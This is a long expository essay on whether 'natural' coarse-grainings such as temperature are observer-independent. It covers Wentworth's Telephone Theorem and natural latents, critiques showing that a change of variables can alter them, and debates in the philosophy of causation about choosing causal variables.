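# Hidden choices of variables, distance and queries behind "natural" coarse-grainings

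## What makes a coarse-graining natural, and what does the definition take as given?

A coarse-graining is a rule that maps many detailed states of a system to one summary state. Physicists call each detailed state a microstate, and the set of microstates with the same summary a macrostate. Temperature is the standard example, since a vast number of arrangements of molecules all count as air at 20 °C. We can define as many coarse-grainings of a system as we like, but nearly all of them are useless. Some researchers hold that the few good ones are features of the world, and that any capable observer would come to use them. Others suspect that they seem good only relative to an observer and what that observer wants to know.

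A four-litre box of air contains about 10^23 molecules, and a full description needs at least six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity. These numbers are the low-level variables, the quantities someone uses to describe the detailed state before summarising it. Almost none of them help predict what the gas will be doing in an hour. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box do help, because they stay constant as long as the box stays shut and insulated, and they determine the temperature and pressure.

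Chaos makes the remaining details unpredictable. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, the researcher Wentworth uses the example of billiard balls, where each collision roughly doubles the error in a ball's direction. At that rate, an error of one part in a billion swamps the prediction after about thirty collisions, and a molecule in room air collides that many times in a few nanoseconds. In binary, the first ten digits of the state at one step depend on the first eleven at the step before, the first twelve at the step before that, and so on back, until the forecast depends on digits that no instrument can measure. The essay *Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator* concludes from this that where a model of hard, bouncing balls fits the gas, even a superintelligence would make the same predictions as a human scientist. It would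 track conserved quantities such as energy and otherwise use the most noncommittal probability distribution compatible with them, which physicists call the Boltzmann distribution.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis extends the idea beyond the gas. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (johnswentworth, 2021) divides it into three claims. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters "far away" from the system has far fewer dimensions than the system does. The second is that these short summaries are the objects and concepts people ordinarily use. The third is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures, human or not, would learn approximately the same summaries. The original qualifies "far away" with "in various senses", and a good deal depends on which sense is meant.

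The examples in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* come mostly from engineering and physics. A gear consists of an enormous number of vibrating atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation. An electrical engineer ignores the molecular motion in a resistor and uses the rule that voltage equals current times resistance. The speed of a sled on a slope could in principle depend on billions of factors, including the phase of the moon, but in practice an experimenter who controls about a dozen gets the same speed every time.

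In the interview, Wentworth also argues from language. A one-megabyte image can take 2^8,000,000 different values, so someone who had to learn an arbitrary rule for which images contain an apple would need about that many labelled examples, whereas a baby needs one or two. The baby must therefore already have a short list of candidate things before hearing the word, and the list must resemble the speaker's. This seems right for humans, but they share a brain design and a planet, so the argument gives much weaker support to the claim about minds in general.

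Wentworth's interest comes from AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. People care about trees, cars and other people, not quantum fields, and specifying what they care about becomes much easier if machines form the same concepts. He describes the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, but testing it requires a definition of the summaries, and he has offered two main ones.

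### What survives a long chain

Both definitions use the mutual information between two variables: the number of bits by which learning one of them reduces your uncertainty about the other, on average. In symbols,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where the entropy H(X) measures uncertainty about X in bits (a fair coin has one bit) and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once you know Y. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

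A causal graph uses arrows to show which variables directly influence which. If a line divides the graph into two pieces, the arrows it cuts form a Markov blanket, which means that the two sides are independent given the values that pass along those arrows. A sealed box is a rough physical example. Between noon and one o'clock, its interior can affect the outside only through the walls or through the box's contents at noon and at one.

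In the interview, Wentworth models the whole physical world as a causal graph. Nothing travels faster than light, so the graph's arrows, which represent direct influence, connect only events that are neighbours in space and time. Around any event M0, one can draw nested blankets M1, M2, M3 and so on, each enclosing the previous one. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem concerns what information about M0 remains in the distant blankets. It is named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line.

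The argument runs in two steps. Since M2 has no access to M0 except through M1, and M3 none except through M2, mutual information with the start can only fall:

I(M0; M1) ≥ I(M0; M2) ≥ I(M0; M3) ≥ … ≥ 0.

The first step is nearly a truism. A sequence that never rises and never drops below zero must level off.

The second step is about what things look like once the sequence has levelled off. The information lost between blanket n and a later blanket n + k equals I(M0; Mn | Mn+k), which is how much Mn could still add about the start for someone who already knew Mn+k. As the losses shrink to nothing, so does this quantity. Someone who examines the earlier blanket and someone who examines the later one then reach the same conclusions about M0. Write fn(Mn) for those conclusions, that is, for the probability distribution over M0 given Mn. In the limit,

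fn(Mn) = fn+1(Mn+1).

So some quantity, computable from each blanket alone, stays the same from one blanket to the next and carries all the surviving information about the start.

In a toy case, the message is two fair bits, and each player passes on the first bit perfectly but flips the second with probability 10%. Of the 2 bits of information in the starting message, 1.53 remain after one step, 1.08 after five and about 1.01 after ten. The total approaches 1, and the surviving quantity is the first bit. For the gas, if the blankets are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times, the surviving quantities are energy, particle number and volume.

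The equality need only hold in the limit, so the definition also admits averages over many noisy copies, which can carry information indefinitely even when no single copy can. Suppose someone measures a piece of string, cuts two new pieces to match and throws the original away, then repeats this with each new piece, making a small independent error of typical size σ in every cut. No length passes unchanged from one generation to the next, but the average length changes less and less, because each generation has twice as many pieces over which the errors can cancel. In the long run, the average is as accurate as one measurement of the original string with an error of size σ.

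The theorem establishes only part of the hypothesis. It gives the form that long-range information must take, which helps anyone searching for it, but it doesn't restrict how many such quantities there are. A world in which a billion of them survived would also satisfy the theorem. In the interview, Wentworth says "presumably" when he moves from "only perfectly conserved information survives" to "most information does not", and he is right to hedge, since that step depends on physics and not on probability theory. A definition that took the theorem's infinite limit literally would also lose quantities that matter only at shorter distances. The rotation speed of a gear matters to someone standing next to the machine but to nobody in another galaxy, so such a definition would discard it along with the details of the atoms.

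### Natural latents

A chain of blankets is awkward to supply, and by 2022 Wentworth had theorems that didn't require one. The most polished version is in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same variables, X1 and X2, and make the same predictions about them. Each agent explains the observations with latent variables, which are variables that a model adds to explain how the given ones are related. Alice's latents may look nothing like Bob's, and Wentworth and Lorell ask when she can be sure that hers translate into his.

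Their answer combines two conditions on a latent, which they write as Λ. Mediation is the condition that X1 and X2 are independent once you know Λ:

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ).

The unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls, for instance, because someone who knew the bias would learn nothing about one roll from another. Redundancy is the condition that you can work out Λ from either variable alone, so that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. Their example is a photograph of a bicycle, where you can tell the colour of the frame from almost any small patch of it. A natural latent is a latent that satisfies both conditions, exactly or approximately. Temperature is the canonical case. If two chunks of a gas at equilibrium are each large enough to measure and not too close together, you can determine the temperature from either one, and once you know the temperature,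 the details of one chunk don't help you predict the details of the other.

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Wentworth and Lorell give the intuition in terms of flow. Whatever X1 and X2 have in common must have passed through the mediator, so the mediator must contain it. The proof is short for two variables and exact conditions. Suppose Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and Λ′ is redundant, so that Λ′ = f1(X1) = f2(X2). Given any value of Λ, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are too. Since both equal Λ′, Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. A variable that is independent of itself can take only one value, so each value of Λ determines the value of Λ′.

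A natural latent over X1 and X2 is unique up to labelling. If Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents, each mediates and each is redundant, so each determines the other, and they differ only as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit. A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains it, and the largest redundant latent, since it contains every other redundant latent. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this is why different minds would converge on it. A system that must predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel has reason to keep the smallest mediator, and a system that must cope with missing inputs has reason to track what is redundant. They expect this convergence but do not prove it.

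They do prove an answer to the question about translation. If Bob's latent can be any mediator, Alice can guarantee that hers is a function of his if and only if hers is natural. The "only if" half holds because X1 is itself a mediator between X1 and X2, since once you know X1, you can learn nothing more about it from X2. The same is true of X2, so Bob could use either one as his latent. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's whichever mediator he chooses, it must therefore be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition.

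Real cases are approximate, but the theorems still apply. Wentworth and Lorell work through the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in the first. The second batch almost determines that result, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. Their theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

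However, natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if X1 and X2 are independent given some quantity that can be computed from either one alone. Take two fair bits that match 90% of the time. They share 0.53 bits of mutual information, but all four combinations occur, so only a constant can be computed from either bit alone, and conditioning on a constant leaves the bits dependent. Using the first bit as the latent gives perfect mediation but a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, so it is a poor approximation.

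Dividing observations into larger parts often helps a variable satisfy redundancy. If each part is a single roll of a die, the die's bias fails redundancy badly, because one roll gives little information about the bias. If the same rolls are grouped into two batches of 500, the bias nearly satisfies redundancy, because either batch yields about the same estimate. Wentworth and Lorell remark that grouping observations in this way typically gives much better error bounds.

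### Three bits

The smallest interesting example has three independent fair bits, T, N1 and N2. Let

X1 = (T, N1) and X2 = (T, N2).

One can think of X1 and X2 as two chunks of gas, T as their shared temperature, which is either high or low, and N1 and N2 as the molecular motion specific to each chunk. X1 and X2 each have 2 bits of entropy. The pair has 3 bits rather than 4 because both include T. The mutual information is therefore 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit.

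T is a natural latent. It is redundant because you can determine it from either X1 or X2 alone. It mediates because, once you know T, the only unknown left in X1 is N1 and the only one left in X2 is N2, and these are independent. The table shows how other candidates fail. For each, it gives the mutual information between X1 and X2 given the candidate (zero means it mediates) and the uncertainty about the candidate given X1 alone and given X2 alone (two zeros mean it is redundant).

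| Candidate latent | Information still shared by X1 and X2 | Uncertainty left given X1 | Uncertainty left given X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| N1 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T and N1 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| T, and whether N1 equals N2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The pair (T, N1) mediates and contains T, as the theorem requires of every mediator, but it also includes a detail of the first chunk that has no bearing on the second. The last row shows that a latent with more information does not necessarily explain more. Given T and whether N1 equals N2, one can work out N2 from N1, so the extra information makes the two chunks dependent, although they are independent given T alone.

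By the uniqueness theorem, every natural latent over this X1 and this X2 is T or a relabelling of T. Alice might call it "hot or cold" and Bob "fast or slow", but they could translate between the two without loss.

### What has to be in place first

None of this gets started until someone has supplied certain inputs. There are four.

1. A set of low-level variables, with probabilities attached. Wentworth and Lorell begin with X, and with two agents who already agree on how likely each value of X is. Nothing in the theorems favours positions and velocities over any other list of numbers that describes the same gas.

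2. A causal graph, or at least a division into parts. The Telephone Theorem needs a graph through which to draw blankets. Natural latents need an X1 and an X2, and Wentworth and Lorell state the assumption openly: the two agents "can agree (or converge) on some way to break up X". In the three-bit example, (T, N1) and (T, N2) came as the parts, and a different grouping of the same three bits can leave T with nothing to mediate.

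3. A notion of distance. For the physical world Wentworth draws the blankets as nested spheres in space and time, but he grants in the AXRP interview that they could have any shape, that they need not be surfaces in spacetime at all, and that blankets drawn in different directions may yield different abstractions. Natural latents have no explicit distance in them. It comes in through the examples, where the chunks of gas must be "not too close together".

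4. A target of prediction. In the Telephone Theorem the target is the start of the chain, and for a natural latent it is whatever one part can reveal about the other. In practice people have narrower aims than that. One reader of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that after the gas law has done its work, a check for wind currents in the box would probably still buy a little more accuracy, and whether that is worth the trouble depends on what one wants to predict and how soon. A related theory, condensation, builds the questions that a store of summaries must answer into the definition itself.

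The objection is that each of these inputs may be the observer's choice. In slides on the Topos Institute's website, Wentworth writes that, empirically, "we can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional". A critic will ask who picks the chunks. The uniqueness theorem shows that there is at most one natural latent for a given X1, X2 and set of probabilities, but it does not rank one choice of X1 and X2 above another. An observer who started from other variables, or divided the world differently, could apply the theorem just as correctly and get a different summary, which would be equally unique for those variables.

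The critic can accept that some choices are better than others and still object that the definitions don't determine which to use. If this objection is right, agreement between two minds is harder to interpret. They might use the same summaries because those are the only natural summaries of the world, or because both started with the same variables, parts, distances and questions.

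## Can a change of variables make a natural summary disappear?

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long critique of Wentworth's programme. One of their objections is that every definition he had offered starts from a list of variables. They argue that different reasonable lists can lead to different summaries, and they give an example with two particles.

Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of the origin. If we describe them by their positions, X1 and X2, we can tell which side they are on from either one, so the side is redundant information. We could instead use their centre of mass and separation, which lose nothing because each pair of variables can be computed from the other. But the separation carries no information about the side, so the side is no longer redundant.

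### Two particles

To put numbers on this, let the two positions follow a joint Gaussian distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with equal spreads and a correlation of 0.9. Then

I(X1; X2) = −½ log₂(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 1.2 bits.

The covariance of the sum and the difference is Var(X1) − Var(X2), which is zero here, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So

I(X1 + X2; X1 − X2) = 0.

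For equal masses, the centre of mass is half the sum, so it shares no information with the separation either. A change of variables can also create shared information. If two independent Gaussian quantities have variances 1.9 and 0.1, their sum and difference have a correlation of 0.9.

The Gaussian pair shares information without having an exact natural latent, since every value of X1 is compatible with every value of X2. A small change to the example produces a natural latent and then removes it. Let a fair coin set S to +1 or −1, and let

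X1 = 10S + E1 and X2 = 10S + E2,

where E1 and E2 are independent Gaussian jitters with a spread of 1. The sign of either position gives S, with less than one error in 10^23 trials, and the positions are independent once you know S. For all practical purposes S is a natural latent.

The centre of mass is 10S + (E1 + E2)/2 and the separation is E1 − E2. These two are exactly independent, so a constant now satisfies both conditions, and by the uniqueness theorem any natural latent over this pair must be constant. Two observers who know the same facts about the particles can therefore both apply the theorem correctly, but S will be a natural latent for only one of them because they use different variables.

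### Three bits, regrouped

The same thing happens with the three independent bits from the earlier example, where T stood for the temperature of a gas and N1 and N2 for the molecular details of two chunks of it. In each row of this table, the two parts together determine all three bits.

| First part | Second part | Shared information | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and N1 | T and N2 | 1 bit | T |
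| T | N1 and N2 | 0 | a constant |
| N1 and T | N1 and N2 | 1 bit | N1 |
| T and N1 | N2, and whether T equals N1 | 1 bit | whether T equals N1 |

In the third row, a molecular detail of one chunk takes over the role of temperature. In the last row, the natural latent is a comparison between the temperature and a detail of the first chunk, a quantity no physicist would see a reason to name.

Listing T twice in the original grouping might seem like cheating. We can avoid it by giving each chunk its own temperature bit, T1 and T2, and supposing that the two always agree. The parts then share 1 bit of information if we group the variables by chunk, as (T1, N1) and (T2, N2), but none if we group them by kind, as (T1, T2) and (N1, N2). Both groupings use each bit once, without mixing any of them into new variables.

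### Which recodings do damage

Replacing X1 with Y1 = g(X1), where g is invertible, doesn't change which latents are natural. Anything you could compute from X1 you can compute from Y1, and anything independent of X1 is independent of Y1. So a latent satisfies mediation and redundancy for the new variables exactly when it did for the old ones, and if it satisfied them approximately, the errors in bits stay the same. For example, one could record the second chunk as N2 together with whether T equals N2, and one can still work out T from that record. The last row of the table differs only in that the second part compares T with a detail of the *other* chunk, and this changes the natural latent.

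Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023), in *The passive symmetries of machine learning*, note that any representation of data involves arbitrary choices by the investigator. These choices play no part in generating the data, so each one gives rise to an exact symmetry. Ideally, a definition of natural summaries would give the same result whatever the investigator chose. Natural latents meet this standard for changes of variables within a part but can fail it for changes across parts.

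Whether a change of variables mixes the parts of a system depends on how the system is divided. Rotating the axes of a laboratory mixes each particle's east–west coordinate with its own north–south coordinate. If each part is a particle, the rotation only relabels coordinates within each part and leaves the information shared between parts unchanged. If one part holds all the east–west coordinates and the other all the north–south coordinates, the same rotation mixes the parts and may create or destroy shared information.

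A relabelling that preserves all the information can still make it hard to use. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a one-way permutation, an invertible function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If one observer has X and another has only the scrambled version, both have the same information, but the second can do almost nothing with it. By the theorem, a translation exists, but an observer with limited computing power may be unable to carry it out.

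Copying variables causes a different problem from mixing them, because it can make all the information count as redundant. An earlier definition by Wentworth counts information as redundant if it survives many rounds of resampling. Each round discards one variable's value and draws a new one from its distribution given all the others. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to the 2023 critique, considers a list in which every variable appears twice. Resampling one copy restores its old value from the other, so all the information is redundant. Natural latents have the same weakness. If X1 and X2 each contain all three bits of the gas example, the natural latent is all three bits.

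Exact copies are artificial, but near-copies are common. Two atoms in a tight chemical bond have almost the same position, and nobody would call that position a high-level concept. Wentworth's remedy is to redraw small sets of variables at once, so that both copies are redrawn together. The appendix favours a similar remedy but points out that it requires a principled choice of how many variables to redraw. If k variables are redrawn at once, the method fails on a list with k + 1 copies of every variable.

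Merging variables can make a summary work better or worse as a natural latent. As we saw, the bias of a die works badly over single rolls and well over two large batches. But if we merge all the rolls into one variable, the bias no longer has separate variables to mediate between.

*Condensation and relevance* describes a similar sensitivity in condensation, the theory that designs a store of summaries around the questions it must answer. One version of the theory counts the symbols in written messages. Even if a coin lands heads 99.999% of the time, recording a single flip takes a whole symbol, so storing the bias has no benefit in this version. If the given variables are long runs of flips, the runs become compressible and the bias becomes worth storing. The essay treats this dependence on how flips are grouped as a blemish and suggests removing it by letting symbols count for different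 amounts.

### Wentworth's appeal to locality

Wentworth replied to the critique by arguing that local causal structure strongly favours one way of dividing up the universe. Its parts influence distant parts only through what lies between them, so he thinks it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five widely separated patches of spacetime. He added that an evolving agent's senses wouldn't normally deliver information from such patches already mixed. Each patch can still be described in different ways, but that is the harmless kind of recoding. He expects these constraints to be more than enough for minds to converge.

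This reply works well for the regrouped bits. If T1 and N1 describe one chunk of gas and T2 and N2 another, then grouping T1 with T2 and N1 with N2 joins variables from different places and separates variables from the same place. But the argument relies on physics and the senses, and neither appears in the mathematics. Wentworth and Lorell write that they typically picture X1 and X2 as separated in space or time, but that the theorems do not require it.

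The critics, who called themselves tentatively sceptical, had two main objections. One was that physicists often describe N particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it. This is surely reasonable, but it isn't local, since the centre of mass depends on every particle. The other was that many changes, each involving only a few neighbouring variables, can combine into a change that involves the whole system if the neighbourhoods overlap.

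### A block of 1,024 particles

A simple model lets us test both sides. Take 1,024 particles in a row, forming a solid block. Someone has shifted the block ten units to the left or to the right, with equal probability, and each particle also jitters independently with a spread of one unit. Write Xi for the distance of particle i from where it started, so that

Xi = D + Ei, with D = +10 or −10.

On this list the shared displacement D is about as natural as a latent can be. You can learn D from any one particle, and once you know it the particles are independent. It is the natural latent between any two particles, or between the two groups in any division of the block. There are about 10^308 such divisions, and because they all give D, two observers who describe the block particle by particle needn't agree on which one to use. Wentworth makes a similar claim about gases, where he expects many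 choices of well-separated chunks to give the same latent, and the claim clearly holds for this block.

We can also describe the particles using their centre of mass, C, and each particle's deviation from it, Ri = Xi − C. C is the average of all the Xi, which equals D plus an average jitter with a spread of only 1/32. D cancels out of every Ri. The deviations sum to zero, so C and the first 1,023 of them are enough to recover every Xi. However we divide this new list in two, the part without C contains no information about D.

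The new list also has a shared quantity that the original list lacked, because the original jitters were independent. If the new list is split with C and 512 deviations on one side and the remaining 511 deviations on the other, the two sides share 4.0 bits, all about jitter. This is because the deviations must nearly cancel, so their total on one side nearly determines their total on the other.

Wentworth can rule out this list because C depends on the whole block. A more local recoding replaces each pair of neighbours with their average and their difference. Both this recoding and its inverse involve only two adjacent particles at a time. But the differences don't contain D, so D is missing from half the variables and is no longer redundant across single variables. The critics had warned that even changes involving very few variables could do this.

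But if we treat each average and its difference as one part, we can compute D from every part again. Grouping neighbouring variables also works for any recoding in which each new variable depends only on old ones at most r places away, and each old variable can be recovered from new ones at most r places away. Any 2r + 1 consecutive new variables are then enough to compute at least one Xi, and hence D. Two such stretches with a large enough gap between them depend on different particles, so they are independent given D, which makes the displacement a natural latent between them. For this block, at least, Wentworth's reply can be proved for recodings that are local in both directions.

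The change of variables has to be local in both directions. In the list X1, X2 − X1, X3 − X2 and so on to the end of the row, every entry involves at most two adjacent particles. Only the first entry contains D. But the inverse is not local, because recovering the last particle's position takes all 1,024 entries.

The pairing step can be repeated on the averages. After one round 512 variables contain D, after two rounds 256, and after ten rounds only one, the centre of mass. Each step replaces at most two numbers. Through the ninth round, one can still keep D as a natural summary by using larger parts, although by the ninth the parts are the two halves of the block, and after the tenth this no longer works. In an infinitely long row, any fixed number of rounds would leave infinitely many parts, so one could call all such recodings local. But a block of 1,024 particles has no natural stopping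 point, and the critics had asked for a theory that also handles finite systems.

The test fails in this example because it relies on redundancy across variables, and the new coordinates collect the block's displacement into a single variable that describes little else. I don't think this shows that physicists who use different coordinates end up with different concepts. A physicist who lists the centre of mass still has the displacement, and the centre of mass is useful because forces between the particles can't move it.

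Positions are not algebraically more basic than the centre of mass, since each list of variables can be computed from the other. Nelson Goodman used the same kind of symmetry in his example of the invented colour "grue". Locality can give a reason to prefer one list if physics determines what the local parts are, but whether it does is a further question. Chan, Lang and Jenner allow that many practical settings may have one intuitively right choice of variables, but they call this extremely speculative and note that there is no good theory for finding it. In their appendix, they rank the dependence on variables among the most important problems for future work.

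### What the agreed split buys

Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper acknowledges the problem, using the word "crucially" to introduce its assumption that Alice and Bob "can agree (or converge) on *some* way" to divide what they observe.

"Some" makes this weaker than it might sound. Alice and Bob need to make the same predictions about only one pair of observables, and they may disagree about everything else. They can also accept more than one split. If they accept both the first and third rows of the table of bits, T is the natural latent for one split and N1 for the other, without contradiction. According to the paper, agents who want to talk still have to work out which natural latent each word stands for.

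The theorem's significance depends heavily on how the agents come to share a split. Two people who want to communicate can agree on one by convention, for instance by pointing at two regions of a gas. The theorem then guarantees that Bob can work out Alice's natural latent over those regions from any mediator he uses, however strange his other concepts are. This is a strong result about translation. But if the agents are supposed to converge on the split without talking, that assumption is itself a small version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, so the theorem can't be evidence for the hypothesis.

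Suppose Alice describes the two particles by their positions, and Bob describes them by their centre of mass and separation. Bob's two numbers together fix both positions, so they mediate between Alice's variables and, by the theorem, must determine S. This is trivial, because they determine everything else about the positions too. The centre of mass alone also reveals S, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. The centre of mass doesn't mediate between the positions, because if you know its exact value, you can calculate one position from the other. If Bob only wants to explain how his own two variables are related, he needs no latent, because they are independent. Even with the theorem, he has no reason to form the concept S unless he also cares about Alice's variables.

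Condensation rests on a similar assumption. *Condensation and relevance* describes both theories as starting from a few given variables that the agents already share, such as the readings of scientific instruments. In a footnote, it explains that the agents need only agree that these variables exist, and can disagree about them in other ways. People with very different theories can read the same dial, but not every instrument measures positions. Callipers measure the distance between two surfaces directly, so someone who had only callipers would not have X1 and X2 among the given variables.

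## Is there a right set of variables for describing causes?

Wentworth defended particle positions by appealing to causal structure, arguing that some lists of variables match the way influence spreads and others don't. But that structure is usually recorded in a causal graph, whose nodes are variables, so whoever chooses the variables also decides where the arrows go.

Take a shed with an electric heater that runs at constant power. The shed loses heat in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, so it settles at a fixed margin above the weather. Write A for the outdoor temperature, B for the indoor temperature and e for the margin, which depends on the heater's setting:

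B = bA + e, with b = 1.

Suppose the temperature in a shed is B = bA + e, where A is the outdoor temperature, e doesn't respond to the weather, and b = 1, so a five-degree drop outside makes the shed five degrees colder. A causes B, so the graph has an arrow from A to B. Now replace B with C = B − bA, which measures how much warmer the shed is than the air outside. The pair (A, C) carries the same information as (A, B), because adding bA to C gives back B. But C equals e, so the graph of A and C has no arrow. If A and e are independent Gaussian variables with equal variances, the mutual information between A and B is half a bit, while that between A and C is zero.

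Longer graphs lose their arrows in the same way. Suppose each variable in a chain equals the one before it plus independent noise. If we instead use the first variable and the differences between consecutive variables, these are all independent, so there is no information passing between blankets for the Telephone Theorem to describe.

The two graphs of the shed match on everything that happens in it, but differ in which actions affect only one variable. An ordinary thermostat that holds the shed at 20 °C acts on B alone in the first list, but makes C depend on the weather in the second. An ordinary dial that sets the heater's power acts on C alone in the second list, but changes how B depends on A in the first.

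### Can data or experiments pick the list?

Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, studies the problem with two particles that stay where they are. Their positions P1 and P2 are independent Gaussian variables with a spread of 1. He describes them again with the variables

U = 2P1 + P2 and V = P1 + 2P2,

which have a correlation of 0.8. Researchers normally explain a correlation by saying that one variable causes the other or that something else causes both. Neither explanation works here. Changing U and leaving V alone has no later effect on V, and the same holds in reverse. The positions aren't hidden causes either, since U and V only redescribe the positions at the same moment. The new list therefore breaks the causal Markov assumption, which implies that causally unconnected variables are independent.

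That does not necessarily make U and V the wrong variables. Spirtes points out that in linear systems with Gaussian noise, infinitely many lists satisfy the assumption. For example, the sum and difference of the two positions are also independent. Without Gaussian noise, the independent components are generally unique, apart from their order and units, and *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso) uses them to detect ill-defined variables. But independence alone would be too strict a test. The independent components of the shed are A and C, so the test would reject indoor temperature, which nobody thinks is ill-defined.

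The same symmetry appears in experiments. If the particles are at 2 and 3, then U = 7 and V = 8. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes U to 3 and V to 6. Changing only U, to 4, moves both particles, to 0 and 4. An experiment that looks like a simple change to one variable in either list looks like a coordinated change to both variables in the other.

Spirtes considers using the particles' locations to break the tie, but doesn't think this settles much. The particles are in different places, so changing U while holding V fixed requires coordinated changes to both, and no signal could coordinate them instantly. But predictions about a manipulation hold even if it came about by accident, and many variables, such as inflation and GDP, don't occupy separate regions. The speed of light is also less of an obstacle than he suggests, because the particles stay put and an experimenter has time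 to measure both and then arrange a joint move.

He does find a practical problem with bad variables. When one variable causes another, a translation that mixes them can produce feedback loops and correlated errors, and he knew of no algorithm proven reliable for graphs with both. This is a reason to prefer lists of variables with simple graphs, but it can't be the only rule. The simplest graph of the shed has no arrows. In every linear system without feedback, a rule of choosing the fewest arrows would replace each variable with its own noise, leaving no causal relations among the variables.

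Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends the translation to linear structural equation models in general, and asks how far experiments or simplicity can narrow the choice. The algebra is short. Let x be a list of variables, W the matrix of their direct effects on one another, and e the noise. For any invertible matrix T, the new list y = Tx obeys an equation of the same form:

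x = Wx + e becomes y = (TWT⁻¹)y + Te.

After rescaling so that no variable appears in its own equation, this is again an ordinary linear model, typically with correlated noise. It also reproduces the outcome of every experiment, if we translate the description of the experiment too. An experimenter could choose between the two lists of variables if they could tell, without relying on either list, which actions intervene on only one variable.

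*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows how easily that independence is lost. In its example, two researchers, Omar and Sofia, have data that fit the shed exactly. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar finds a way to make B equal 5, but A changes as well. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A too, and tells him to try again without disturbing it. When he succeeds, she says her prediction has come true. The prediction could hardly have failed, even if B caused A, because she would count an action as an intervention on B only if A stayed the same.

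They prove that this trouble is general. On the natural reading of "intervention", every causal model that fits the passive observations is automatically correct about interventions too, so no experiment can refute it. They also prove that no reading can avoid this circularity and keep four properties that seem desirable, and they examine five readings that avoid it by giving up at least one of them. In the shed, we know what a thermostat does from the physics of heaters, before anyone draws a graph. Circularity is a greater danger in fields where people rely mainly on the graph to work out what an action did.

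### Total cholesterol

A coarse variable can also fail to specify an experiment at all. Total cholesterol combines two main kinds, LDL and HDL. In a simplified example from Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
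| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Raising total cholesterol from low to medium cuts the risk from 40% to 10% if HDL rises, but increases it to 80% if LDL rises. Setting the total to medium therefore has no single effect on risk. A randomised trial would give a number, but it would depend on how the trial's diet or drug changed HDL and LDL, and researchers couldn't tell this from the results.

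Spirtes and Scheines also consider a version in which the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, the sum of HDL and LDL. Every way of reaching a medium total then has the same effect on heart disease, so summing the two doesn't make the intervention ambiguous for that purpose. The intervention remains ambiguous for another disease in the example, which depends on HDL alone. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, concludes more generally that whether an intervention is well-defined depends on the effect of interest and on the study.

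Passive data can sometimes distinguish a good total from a bad one. In the first version, the HDL-related disease affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of those with low HDL. Among people with a medium total, the figures imply that heart disease affects 36% of those who have the HDL-related disease and 77% of those who don't, so the total leaves out information relevant to heart disease. In the second version, the other disease gives no further information about heart disease once the total is known. This independence is much like the mediation condition on a natural latent. Spirtes and Scheines show that an analyst who finds it can, under their assumptions, predict the effect of changing the total without knowing about HDL or LDL.

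Sometimes even full knowledge of the parts doesn't settle how to change a variable. In another of Spirtes's examples, two bits are independent, and a third variable records whether they differ. Someone who wants to change only the third variable must flip one of the bits, but the bits are symmetric, so there is no reason to choose one over the other.

### Criteria for choosing variables

James Woodward, the leading defender of the interventionist theory of causation, holds that X causes Y if some ideal manipulation of X would change Y. He thinks some sets of variables are better than others, and has proposed several criteria for choosing among them. The main criteria appear below, with what someone must specify before applying each one.

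| Criterion | What it asks for | What someone must specify first |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined interventions | Setting the variable has a definite effect | The effect of interest |
| Independent interventions | Each variable can take any of its values, whatever the others are | The rest of the list |
| Practical control | People can measure the variable and change it | The people and their equipment |
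| Stability | The causal relation survives changes in circumstances | The range of circumstances |
| Proportionality | Changes in the cause line up with changes in the effect | The effect, and the alternatives to the cause |
| Sparseness | A few causal relations account for the data | The rest of the list |

Practical control refers explicitly to the investigator. Well-defined interventions and proportionality refer to aims less directly, through the effect that someone wants to explain. The demand for independent interventions doesn't refer to anyone's aims, but it doesn't decide the cases above, because both lists for the shed meet it, as do both of Spirtes's lists for the particles. It does exclude a list containing A, B and C together, since any two of them fix the third.

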